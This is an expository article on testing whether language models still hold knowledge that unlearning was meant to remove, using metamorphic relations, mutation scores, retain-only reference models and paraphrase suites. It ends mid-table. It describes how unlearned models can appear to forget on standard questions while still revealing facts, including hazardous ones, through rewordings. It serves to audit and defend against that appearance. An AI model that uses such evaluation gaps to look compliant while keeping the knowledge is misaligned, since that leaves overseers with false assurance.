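# Metamorphic and mutation testing of whether a language model still holds removed knowledge

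## Unlearning and the two testing methods

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. This is hard with language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. Their behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A model learns facts from its training text along with grammar and style, and no index shows which weights hold which fact. The developer therefore can't delete a fact like a row in a database, and instead adjusts the weights until the model stops giving the fact, then says that the knowledge is gone.

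Two software testing methods are suited to checking whether a language model still holds knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a systematic way and compares the outputs, which helps when nobody can specify the correct output in advance. Mutation testing introduces known faults into a program to check whether its tests detect them. Both methods are decades old, and neither was originally developed for unlearning.

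### Why developers remove knowledge, and how

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives privacy, copyright and safety as the reasons for unlearning. The privacy case rests on laws such as Europe's GDPR and California's CCPA, which let people ask a company to remove their data. Copyright is a concern when a model can reproduce the text of a book that was not licensed for training. The safety concern is that a model trained on enough material about pathogens or computer break-ins may help someone who wants to do harm.

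The same basic terms apply in all three cases, and *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines them formally. The full training data D consists of the forget set F, whose influence should be removed, and the retain set R, whose influence should stay. Training on D produces the original model. An unlearning procedure takes the original model and F and returns the unlearned model. Training on R alone produces the retain-only model, which is the standard for true absence because it was never trained on F. Since training involves chance, the same data can produce many slightly different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned model to follow the same probability distribution as models trained on R. Approximate unlearning requires only that its weights or behavior come close.

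A retain-only model can still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. If asked where an unfamiliar author was born, it may well guess a city from the author's name, and sometimes the guess will be right. An unlearned model that gets a few answers right may therefore have none of the removed knowledge left.

The most direct way to get a retain-only model is to delete the forget set and train again from scratch. Wichert and Sikdar, in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, call this infeasible because current datasets and models are so large, and a company that receives deletion requests every week would have to retrain repeatedly. Xue and colleagues describe an exact method called SISA that requires less computation. It splits the training data into shards, trains a small model on each and combines their outputs, so a deletion requires retraining only the shard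 that held the data. But the developer has to build the system this way from the start, and a fact that appears all over the internet will be in many shards.

Most unlearning of language models is approximate and usually consists of further training. Gradient ascent raises the loss (the penalty for predicting a text badly) on the forget set. Preference training, best known in the form of negative preference optimization, lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model. Representation steering, the subject of *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), redirects the model's internal activations on forget-set text so that later layers receive little usable information. Refusal-style training teaches the model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know".

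Unlearning methods differ in their side effects. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes gradient ascent as a risk to the knowledge the developer wants to keep, and negative preference optimization as more stable. Developers commonly also train the model on retained data to limit the damage. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a general survey, also covers methods that control the model while it is running and don't change its weights. The knowledge therefore stays in the weights, regardless of what the model outputs.

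Each of these procedures trains the model to respond differently to particular pieces of text, rather than finding the fact and removing it. A developer has to measure how far the change spreads to other wordings, other languages or neighboring facts. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported results vary with how experimenters built the target, what data the model kept, and which tests they used to try to recover the knowledge.

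### Two benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. No model can have read about these people elsewhere, so the experimenter controls exactly what a model learns about them. Fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on all 4,000 pairs produces the original model. The experimenter then makes this model unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the starting model on only the remaining authors produces the retain-only model, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a language model from scratch. TOFU is convenient because anyone can query this retain-only model as the standard for true absence.

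*Confess What You Know* (2026) illustrates the output of unlearning with a TOFU question about an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The correct answer states that the author is part of the LGBTQ+ community. A model that had memorized the fact gave this answer, and three unlearned models gave it with small changes of wording. Of three other unlearned models, one made up a different attribute ("identifies as a female"), one fell into meaningless repetition, and one expressed uncertainty. A test that checks only for the correct phrase would pass these three models. Yet each of their answers could come from a model that has lost the fact or from one that still holds it and has learned to answer differently.

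WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, also dates from 2024 but tests real knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. Developers hope an unlearned model will fall to about that level while keeping its scores on ordinary subjects. A retain-only model is hard to produce for this benchmark because the hazardous knowledge comes from material scattered throughout the original training data, which would have to be filtered before training again. Testers usually use the guessing rate instead, but it is a rough substitute because a model trained on no hazardous text could still rule out an absurd option and beat 25 percent.

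### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is right. For a program that sorts a list, the oracle is trivial, since anyone can check that the list is in order. Many programs have no such check, or only one that takes a lot of work, and this is called the oracle problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that the problem is severe for language models because a question can have several acceptable answers, the same question may get a different answer the next time, and people who label outputs by hand may disagree about what "correct" means.

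Unlearning is harder still to test because the property under test is an absence. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, point out that "the model has forgotten" rarely has a perfect oracle, so testers must rely on indirect evidence, which can conflict. Xue and colleagues cite work in which the same model passed one verification criterion and failed another, and they warn that a provider could publish only the flattering result. Retraining would not settle the matter for outsiders either, because someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell from it that the retraining took place (*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs*, 2026).

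Metamorphic testing works without an oracle for individual outputs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) to get more out of tests that a program had already passed. Testers normally learn nothing new from a passed test, but Chen, Cheung and Yiu used it to design another test for errors that the first could have missed.

For example, suppose a programmer has written a routine to compute sin x but has no table of sines to check it against. Since sin x = sin(π − x) for every x, the programmer can run the routine on 1 and on π − 1 and compare the results. If the routine uses only the first three terms of the series for sine, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, it returns 0.8417 for the first input and 0.8800 for the second. These should be equal, so the programmer can tell that the routine is wrong without knowing the true value of either sine.

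The equation is a metamorphic relation, a rule stating how outputs must relate when the input changes in a known way. The number 1 is the source input and π − 1 the follow-up input. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the program. If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ, and a test fails when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. The method is efficient because testers can apply one metamorphic relation to as many source inputs as they generate.

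Passing a metamorphic test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A routine that returns zero for every input satisfies sin x = sin(π − x). Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe the same problem with testing language models, where a model that repeats the same falsehood under every rewording looks consistent and passes. An unlearned model that answers "I don't know" to every wording of a question is also consistent, whether or not its weights still contain the knowledge.

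The relations are less exact in language than in trigonometry. A typical one is that a model should give the same answer to x₁ and its paraphrase x₂. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18 percent of the tests failed. They checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60 percent were real faults. Most of the others were false alarms, in which a supposed paraphrase had changed the meaning or two acceptable answers differed in form. Such false alarms are hard to avoid, and newer, better models would not prevent them, because the ambiguity lies in the sentences and in the comparison of the answers. Anyone who tests unlearning with reworded questions can expect to spend a similar share of the work checking the rewordings.

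### Mutation testing

Mutation testing examines the tests. The idea goes back to the 1970s, and a very small program is enough to show it:

```
def bill(price, tip):
    total = price + tip
    return total
```

This program has one test, which checks that a price of 20 and a tip of 0 give 20. The program passes. Changing one operator, so that the second line reads `total = price - tip`, produces a broken copy called a mutant. The mutant survives, meaning that it still passes the test, because 20 − 0 is also 20. Its survival shows that no test uses a nonzero tip. A second test, which checks that a price of 20 and a tip of 3 give 23, kills the mutant, meaning that the mutant fails it by returning 17.

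Mutation testing tools apply a fixed list of small changes, called mutation operators, at every place in the program where one fits, and run the test suite on each mutant. In the classical method, as described in *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), before running the mutants the tester sets aside any test that the original program fails, because such a test cannot show that a mutant is different.

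Some mutants cannot be killed. If the second line becomes `total = tip + price`, the program gives the same result for every pair of numbers, and blaming the tests for missing the change would be absurd. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) calls these equivalent mutants and leaves them out of the mutation score:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ non-equivalent mutants

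If six of ten mutants are killed and one of the other four is equivalent, the score is 6/9, or about 67 percent. Ma and colleagues divide by all the mutants, which would give 60 percent. The difference matters more when equivalent mutants are common, and identifying them can take a lot of work.

Mutation testing assumes that tests that catch artificial faults will also catch real ones. The usual argument is that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so real mistakes tend to be small, like mutants. *What Are We Really Testing* cites earlier studies in which mutants proved to be valid substitutes for real faults. That evidence comes from ordinary code. Mutants for unlearning tests need their own justification, because a fact that survives unlearning is not a programming mistake.

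The surviving mutants are often more useful than the mutation score. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) stresses that they reveal which classes of fault an oracle fails to detect, and notes that researchers now apply mutation testing to language models that grade other systems' output. Unlearning tests often rely on such a grader to decide whether an answer contains the removed fact, and a grader that misses half of the disclosures will make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has.

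Mutation testing and metamorphic testing also work together. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) added metamorphic tests to test suites for four pieces of numerical software, including a least-squares solver. The mutation scores rose because the added tests caught planted faults that the existing suites had missed.

### Two meanings of "mutation"

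The word "mutation" has a second use in software testing. In fuzzing, a tester alters valid inputs, at random or by rule, and runs a program on these "mutations" to find faults that make it crash or misbehave. Mutation testing instead changes the program and keeps the tests fixed, to find faults in the tests.

Papers on language models use "mutation" for both planted faults and changed inputs. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that generates "semantically equivalent mutated queries", which are reworded questions that serve as follow-up inputs in a metamorphic test. Mazhar and Galhotra call their approach "causal fuzzing". From here on, "mutant" means a program or model with a planted fault unless otherwise stated, and "follow-up question" means a reworded question.

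### How far the two fields have met

Mazhar and Galhotra's *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* comes closest to bringing unlearning into software testing, treating the check as a software engineering problem. They say a test should cover indirect traces of the data, show where a trace persists, use few enough resources to run after every batch of deletions, and need no access to the model's internals. They propose "metamorphic-style relations" to address the lack of a test oracle. Their experiments use tabular data about people, such as income and health records, and they leave text as an open problem.

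A follow-up paper by the same two researchers, *CAFÉ* (2026), tests for a removed feature by changing it and tracing the causal consequences. *CAFÉ* explicitly applies metamorphic relations to unlearning. It also does something close to mutation testing by planting failures at known places in artificial models to see whether the method can locate them. It calls these "seeded failures" but computes no mutation score. *CAFÉ* covers tables and images. For text, it describes the difficulty as specifying what else in a passage should change when a tester edits one person or attribute.

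Language model researchers have separately arrived at similar practices. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that a model's denial of a fact when asked directly is often not enough, because the model may still be able to infer the fact from related knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* cites studies in which erased facts persisted through paraphrases and logical associations. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (2025) turns the forget set into a network of facts and removes any that the retain set also contains. It then treats each remaining link as a "minimal testable unit" and tries to write questions for all of them, which a software tester would recognize as a coverage criterion. Like metamorphic testing, these practices use a source question, a transformation and a comparison, but they usually don't state explicitly what relation the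 answers should satisfy. Without that relation, it is hard to say whether a changed answer counts as a failure.

The testing literature has a matching gap. Zheng and colleagues searched for studies on metamorphic testing and language models up to the end of April 2026, and none of the 93 they reviewed is about unlearning. The closest ones test for memorization. In one, de Koning and colleagues rewrote the code in program-repair benchmarks without changing what it did. The models' repair success fell, and the drop correlated with signs that the models had seen the original code in training. Unlearning tests would check for the opposite pattern, where a model fails on the familiar question but succeeds on the altered one.

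Searches in December 2026 found no study that applies both methods by name to an unlearned language model. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) presents a way of removing knowledge and is unrelated to metamorphic testing, despite its title. The searches may well have missed work under other names, since the vocabulary varies so much. Mutation testing seems to be the missing half, because many researchers vary their questions but a published mutation score for a set of unlearning questions is hard to find. Without some such measure, a report of zero leaks could mean that the model has lost the facts or that the questions were too weak to reach them.

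## Turning a removal claim into a testable relation

The usual metamorphic relation for language models, that a reworded question should get the same answer, doesn't work for unlearning. If a tester asks in two ways where an author in the forget set was born, the original model satisfies the relation by naming the right city both times. A model that always answers "I don't know" also satisfies it. A retain-only model, which never learned the fact, can violate it by guessing Lisbon for one wording and Porto for the other. A useful relation must account for whether the answers contain the fact and how often a model without the fact would give it anyway.

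### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a tester asks a source question and one follow-up question, and marks whether each answer contains the fact. A refusal and a wrong answer both count as "not answered".

| Source question | Follow-up question | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Answered | The model still gives the fact. Removal failed, unless a retain-only model would answer too. |
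| Not answered | Answered | Suppression: the model holds the fact but doesn't give it in reply to the usual question. |
| Answered | Not answered | The fact is still available in at least one wording. The follow-up may be harder, or its meaning may have changed. |
| Not answered | Not answered | Absence, suppression that covers both wordings, general damage to the model, or a follow-up that even the original model could not answer. |

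If a model gives no answer when asked for an author's birthplace but names the correct city after the question's words are reordered, that is a sign the fact was suppressed rather than removed. Reordering the words adds no information about the birthplace, so the model must already have had the fact, barring a lucky guess. The inference fails if the follow-up question narrows the options, for example by mentioning the country. A tester can check for this by putting the same follow-up to a retain-only model.

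This outcome seems to be common. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) warns that existing evaluations may substantially overestimate forgetting, because a model can stop answering some forms of a question and still keep the knowledge. Its evaluation takes the worst result across direct, indirect and reversed questions, and every unlearning method compared scored worse under it than under an earlier protocol.

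Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found a similar pattern in a more tightly controlled experiment. They trained small open models on invented facts, in 45 combinations of model and random seed. For each combination, they also trained a retain-only model by repeating the training without the forget set. They then produced 820 unlearned models and scored them on wordings not used in training or unlearning. Among the models made with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or a related method, 77 to 87 percent still showed knowledge of the forget set on the new wordings.

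A model's failure to answer both the first question and the follow-up is the weakest evidence in the table. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the damage that can cause this. After gradient ascent, a model that should have described the professions of an invented author's parents just repeated the word "always". It scored 0.00 on all three of the paper's measures, which would count as perfect forgetting. A tester can detect this kind of damage by asking about unrelated subjects, and can detect a useless follow-up by checking whether the original model can answer it. Suppression that covers both wordings is harder to rule out, so a suite needs many different transformations.

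The table also depends on marking the answers correctly. In another example from Li and colleagues, a model had memorized the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." Negative preference optimization lowered the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." A tester who scored only the memorized sentence would put this model in the wrong row. Li and colleagues attribute the reworded answer to a squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so lowering one raises others, and most of the gain goes to answers that were already likely, which tend to be rewordings of the original.

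But a retain-only model might well guess "English" too, so a tester can't call the answer a leak without a comparison.

### A relation with a reference model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of what researchers call unlearning is a promise about outputs, and that a removal claim needs an explicit reference model. If a developer claims that a model behaves as if it had never trained on certain documents, the reference is a retain-only model, meaning one trained only on the retained documents. If a fact from the removed documents also appears in the retained ones, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give it. If the developer instead claims that the model will never reveal the fact, even a retain-only model can break that promise by guessing or by drawing on retained data.

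Removal claims about a person or topic are vaguer than those about documents. Yoon and colleagues ask whether "forget Stephen King" covers the facts of the writer's life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film versions. They also note that it is unclear whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A tester has to settle such questions before writing tests.

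For a claim about documents, the relation is:

s_U(t(q)) ≤ s_O(t(q)) + ε, for every forget-set question q and every transformation t in the suite

Here s_U is the unlearned model's score on the transformed question, s_O is the retain-only model's score on the same question, and ε is the tolerance. The score can be the probability of the correct answer or the share of sampled answers that contain the fact. The suite includes the transformation that leaves a question unchanged, so the relation also covers the source questions.

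In the sine example, the tester ran one program on two inputs and compared the results. Here the tester runs two models on the same input, a method called differential testing, and uses the transformations to generate the inputs. The original model fails the relation wherever the forget set gave it a real advantage, while a retain-only model that guesses inconsistently passes. A model fails if even one transformation gets the model to reveal the fact, however well it does on average.

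The tolerance can't be zero, since two retain-only models trained on the same data will differ a little. Yang and Yeung measured this variation by training three such models for one combination in each of five model families and comparing their scores fact by fact. They took the 90th percentile of the differences as the noise level, which ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the families, with a median of 0.93. A nat is a unit of log-probability. A difference of 0.93 nats means that one model gives the answer about 2.5 times the probability that the other does, and a difference of 2.92 nats means about 18 times. With a much tighter tolerance, a tester would fail models that had never seen the forget set.

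In Yang and Yeung's study, the retain-only model met a fixed set of criteria in only 1 of the 45 combinations. The criteria included limits on damage to retained knowledge, and their thresholds were chosen without this check. It is therefore worth training a second retain-only model and running it through the suite against the first before testing an unlearned model.

The relation sets only an upper limit, so it is weaker than approximate unlearning, which requires closeness in both directions. A model that refuses every question passes, and a model with all of its knowledge intact can pass too. Yang and Yeung built an intact model that subtracted a fixed penalty from the original model's score for each forget-set answer just before it generated its output. Their one-sided screen accepted this model in 28 of 45 combinations. A fuller set of output checks, which also compared the scores in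 both directions, still accepted it in 12.

### Residual access

A pass or a fail doesn't show how much of the knowledge is left. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measure this by placing the unlearned model on a scale between the other two:

R = (pU − pO) / (pFT − pO)

R is the residual access, and each p is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. U stands for the unlearned model, O for the retain-only model and FT (for "fine-tuned") for the original model. To compute p, Skow and colleagues feed the model the correct answer one token at a time, record the probability it gave each next token, and adjust for the answer's length. R is 0 when the unlearned model does no better than the retain-only model, and 1 when unlearning has achieved nothing.

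Suppose the forget set contains the fact that a certain novelist trained as a nurse. The tester asks about it directly, in a paraphrase, and in a language the model handles badly.

| Question | pFT | pO | pU | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source question | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Translation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

On the source question, the original model's advantage over the retain-only model is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. The unlearned model's advantage is only 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02, so R = 0.02 / 0.80 = 0.025, and the fact seems to be gone. On the paraphrase, R = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, so two fifths of the advantage remains. With a tolerance of 0.10, the unlearned model passes on the source question and fails on the paraphrase, which is the pattern of suppression.

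The translation has the lowest R of the three, but this is poor evidence of removal because the original model could barely answer in that language, so there was hardly any advantage to remove. Small errors also change R much more here. If pU were 0.07 instead of 0.05, R would rise from 0 to 0.29, whereas the same 0.02 difference changes R by only 0.025 on the source question. The translation only just meets the criteria that Skow and colleagues use in their analysis of the languages where most access remains, which excludes any question for which pFT is below 0.10 or the original model's advantage is below 0.05.

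The mean can also mislead, since the three values average 0.14, which might look acceptable even though a user can get the fact with the paraphrase alone. Skow and colleagues report both the maximum and the mean for this kind of comparison.

A gap like the one between the first two rows also appears in real experiments. Yang and Yeung examined the common practice of judging an unlearned model by how closely it matches the retain-only model on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, the models rated adequate this way assigned the forget-set facts log-probabilities 2.82 nats higher than if they had never learned them, making the facts about 17 times as probable. A tester who stops at the source question could easily approve such a model.

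R can also be negative. If pU on the source question were 0.01, R would be −0.04 / 0.80 = −0.05, meaning the unlearned model would be less likely to give the right answer than a model that had never seen the fact. Training a model to avoid an answer can cause this, as can the kind of collapse that produced "always". Avoidance may itself reveal information about the answer. If a model chooses the correct option on only 5 percent of four-option questions, far below the 25 percent expected by chance, anyone who notices can rule out the options it chooses most often.

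Negative values also cancel positive ones in an average. Skow and colleagues tested GradDiff, a version of gradient ascent that adds training on retained data. Average removal across other languages was 110.5 percent, an R of about −0.11, but in the worst language for each model, an average of 26 percent of the access remained. Mazhar and Galhotra found a similar cancellation in tabular data. In a model that predicted drug use, education seemed to have little overall influence because it lowered the predicted risk through one set of personality traits and raised it through another. It is safer to report negative values separately, or to count them as zero when averaging.

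### Choosing the facts

The relation needs a list of questions, but a forget set is often plain text, such as a novel or a batch of news articles. In *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built the network of facts mentioned earlier from such text. They called their system HANKER and renamed it LUCID in a later version, *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

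A language model trained for this task extracts facts from the forget set and the retain set as triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School), which form a knowledge graph. The system removes triples that appear in both sets, then gives each remaining triple and its source passage to another language model, which writes up to five questions about the triple.

Jiang and colleagues applied this to MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and books. MUSE had used only 100 questions to test for knowledge.

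| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted from the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Facts left after dropping shared ones | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Of these, facts that MUSE's own questions touch | 102 | 473 |
| Questions written by the system | 69,609 | 111,855 |
| Accuracy of extracted facts, from a manual check | 76% | 61% |

About a third of the facts in each forget set were also in the retain set. A correctly unlearned model should still answer questions about these facts, so those questions are unfair tests of removal. When Jiang and colleagues left them in, the News suite had 126,224 questions, and one unlearned model gave every word of the expected answer on 18,166. Without them, it did so on 4,853 of 69,609. They report a 73 percent drop in detected cases, but part of that drop comes from asking fewer questions. As a share of the suite, the rate roughly halved, from 14 percent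 to 7 percent.

Splitting the text into single facts matters because a tester can otherwise mistake partial removal for complete removal. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, analyze requests to delete several items at once. Suppose a request covers two facts, and a tester's score responds only to the loss of one. The score will appear to work because it correctly separates models that lost both facts from models that kept both, but a model that lost only that one fact will also pass. Scoring each fact separately avoids this problem.

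A large suite isn't necessarily a sensitive one, though. Jiang and colleagues describe a "142-fold increase in detection power" on News because their questions revealed 4,688 cases of memorized knowledge in the original model, compared with 33 for MUSE's. But their suite has 69,609 questions and MUSE's has 100, so their detection rate is under 7 percent, compared with 33 percent for MUSE. Even under a looser standard that accepts answers with the same meaning, the original model answered only about a third of the new questions. The unlearned model's failure to answer the rest is no sign of removal, as with the translation in the worked example.

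Another weakness is that about a quarter of the News facts and two fifths of the Books facts misstated the text in some way, so a tester would need to check the facts before relying on any individual result. The questions can also stray from the fact. In the example that Jiang and colleagues give the question-writing model, the triple links Lent to the Greek Orthodox Church, but one of the two sample questions asks how long Lent lasts. A model could answer that from general knowledge without having seen the passage.

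The system also finds shared facts by exact matching. If the retain set gives the same birthplace under a differently named relation, the fact stays in the suite and a correct answer is mistaken for a leak. Exact matching also misses facts that a model could infer from several retained facts. A retain-only model corrects for both problems because it can also answer these questions from the retained data, so its score pO rises toward pFT and the question gets little weight. Removing shared facts carefully therefore matters most for testers who have no retain-only model.

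### When there is no retain-only model

*PULSE* (2025) points out that benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE test only knowledge from fine-tuning, while real removal requests may concern knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Retraining from that stage is rarely feasible, so many testers need a substitute for it.

A substitute reference whose pO is too low makes leaks look larger than they are, and one whose pO is too high makes them look smaller. In the paraphrase row of the worked example, pO was 0.05 and R was 0.40. If the true pO were 0.20, R would be 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

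Invented control facts are the easiest option. Yang and Yeung made up facts of the same kind as those in the forget set, trained no model on them, and checked whether each unlearned model still assigned higher probability to the forget-set facts than to the controls. Some facts are easier to guess than others, so they measured every score relative to the base model, which had learned neither group. This screen rejected the original model in all 45 combinations and accepted the retain-only model in 44. The screen needs enough controls, though. With four controls for four forget-set facts, it could not reject any of the 820 unlearned models, and with sixteen it rejected 498.

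The same screen failed on TOFU. TOFU's facts are partly predictable from the style of the retained ones, so the retain-only model predicted the forget-set answers fairly well, with a loss of roughly 0.5 to 2 nats. The loss on new invented questions was about 8 nats. An unlearned model that behaved like the retain-only model could not reach that level, and the screen rejected every candidate. Yang and Yeung prove that better tuning would not help, because two cases can look identical to a tester who has only control facts. If the forgotten fact can be inferred from the retained data in one case but not in the other, no single threshold is right for both.

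They do offer a way to detect the problem by putting the relevant retained evidence before the question and measuring how well the base model then predicts the answer. In 25 controlled runs, an estimate based on this check ranked cases almost exactly as a real retain-only model did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But for pretraining knowledge, there is usually no base model from before the facts were learned. A tester would have to find another way to match the controls to the real facts in difficulty, and a bad match could be mistaken for a leak or hide a real one.

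An older model can serve as the reference if the fact is recent enough. For example, a model whose training data ended in 2023 can't have learned the outcome of a 2025 court case. Yoon and colleagues accept a strong checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the forget set arrived as one possible proxy. But an older model also lacks everything else that happened since, including retained documents from which the newer model could legitimately infer the fact. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, going back to the base model raised the loss on retained facts to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the retain-only model. Using an older model as the reference is therefore likely to exaggerate leaks. It also won't work for facts that have been public for decades.

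Training on filtered data comes closest to producing a real retain-only model. *Hubble* (2025) provides models for studying memorization, some of them pretrained on data with specially inserted texts. The models trained without those texts serve as the reference. *Hubble* tested three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. None brought performance on the forget set to the reference level while leaving the rest of the model's performance unchanged.

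This works for *Hubble* because its developers inserted the texts and know where they are. Filtering out a fact that occurs naturally is much harder. If the filter misses copies, the reference still holds the fact and R comes out too low. If the filter removes too much, the reference also lacks knowledge that should have been retained. Training a smaller model on the filtered data saves money, but that model will probably guess less well than the one under test. Yoon and colleagues list smaller models among the acceptable proxies and recommend that anyone using a proxy state what it does and does not approximate.

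Even a true retain-only model has limits as a reference. Luo and colleagues trained 502 small models, which were not language models, leaving out one known example at a time, so each deletion was certain. A test based on the models' outputs missed many of the deletions. For 7.8 percent of the examples, the test could detect the deletion only when it could use a wider set of the models' internal activations. Similarly, if the original and retain-only versions of a language model give a fact nearly the same probability on every question in the suite, pFT − pO is close to zero and the answers can't show whether unlearning worked.

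## Rewording and translating the question

To use the relation, a tester needs ways to transform a question. The simplest are rewording and translating it, neither of which should add information about the fact. Another language model can easily write thousands of these follow-up questions, but checking that each one still asks for the same fact takes more work. If many of them are bad paraphrases, the tests can report false leaks or miss real ones.

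### Keeping the fact and the answer fixed

In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) propose an unlearning method that applies forgetting pressure only until the model reaches a set target. To test whether their results held under rewording, they had a GPT model write one paraphrase of each of 1,017 TOFU questions. Their paraphrasing prompt is worth reusing.

Several of its rules keep the question valid. The paraphrase must keep the exact meaning, the correct answer, and the type of question, and must neither add nor drop information. Without the rule about type, the model could turn "Where was she born?" into "Was she born in Lisbon?", which contains a possible answer. Other rules force the wording to change. The paraphrase must use a new sentence structure, overlap with the original as little as possible, and never copy more than three words in a row. There is also a warning against swapping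 a concept for a related one, such as a novelist's genre for the novelist's themes, which would change the correct answer.

These demands conflict, because the more words a paraphrase changes, the more likely it is to change the meaning. Choi and colleagues therefore measured both. Word overlap with the original questions was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 (by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps). Similarity of meaning averaged 0.93, where 1 is identical. They measured it by using a small model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists.

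Such averages show that the paraphrases generally have new wording and stay on topic, but not that any particular one is valid. Of the three examples that Choi and colleagues print, two look wrong. One turns "What does Hsiao Yun-Hwa identify as in terms of gender?" into "How does Hsiao Yun-Hwa classify herself regarding gender?" The added pronoun doesn't suggest TOFU's answer, that the author is part of the LGBTQ+ community, but it would have given away a more ordinary one. The other example changes the birth date 05/11/1991 to May 11. TOFU seems to put the day first, since it writes 08/09/1956 for an author born on the 8th of September, so the date probably means 5 November. A model that still has all its knowledge of the author might fail to connect the new date with them. A similarity score is unlikely to catch either problem, because a pronoun or a swapped day and month hardly changes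 what the sentence is about.

Mistakes of this kind are common in metamorphic testing of language models. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. One transformation, meant to introduce a harmless misspelling, changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Repeating a test doesn't expose such errors, because the input is still wrong each time. When Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests nine more times, 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21 percent of the real faults.

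In question answering, 31 percent of the false alarms arose because the software comparing the two answers did not recognize that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same thing. Unlearned models express ignorance in many ways, so comparing their answers with each other would constantly cause this problem. The relation for removal claims avoids it by scoring each answer only on whether it contains the fact.

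That relation sets only an upper limit, so when a garbled paraphrase makes the model fail, the result looks like successful removal. Nobody reads through the passed tests, so garbled questions can stay in a suite indefinitely unless the tester also puts every follow-up question to the original model. A paraphrase that gives the answer away can cause a false leak, but the tester will probably notice it when reading through the leaks.

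Valid paraphrases can be much harder for the original model than the standard questions. In Choi and colleagues' tests with 20 authors in the forget set, rewording lowered the original model's score from 84.5 to 67.0 percent on forget-set questions and from 81.3 to 56.8 percent on retained TOFU questions. Its score fell by only 4 points on questions about real authors and 1 point on questions about general facts. The paraphrases scored about the same on similarity of meaning in all four groups, so bad paraphrases are not an obvious explanation. More likely, the fine-tuning data gave each TOFU fact in one wording, while the pretraining data gave the real facts in many. If so, a paraphrase test on TOFU has less knowledge to detect than scores on the standard questions suggest.

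### One paraphrase or many

Choi and colleagues found few additional leaks when they used one paraphrase per question. The table shows the percentage of forget-set questions that each model answered correctly, as judged by another language model. The percentages for the unlearned models are averages over repeated runs.

| Model | TOFU's wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5 | 67.0 |
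| Unlearned with BLUR | 28.75 | 27.0 |
| Unlearned with Sharp Min–Max | 0.35 | 3.46 |
| Unlearned with PDU | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Unlearned with SAUL | 0.30 | 1.48 |

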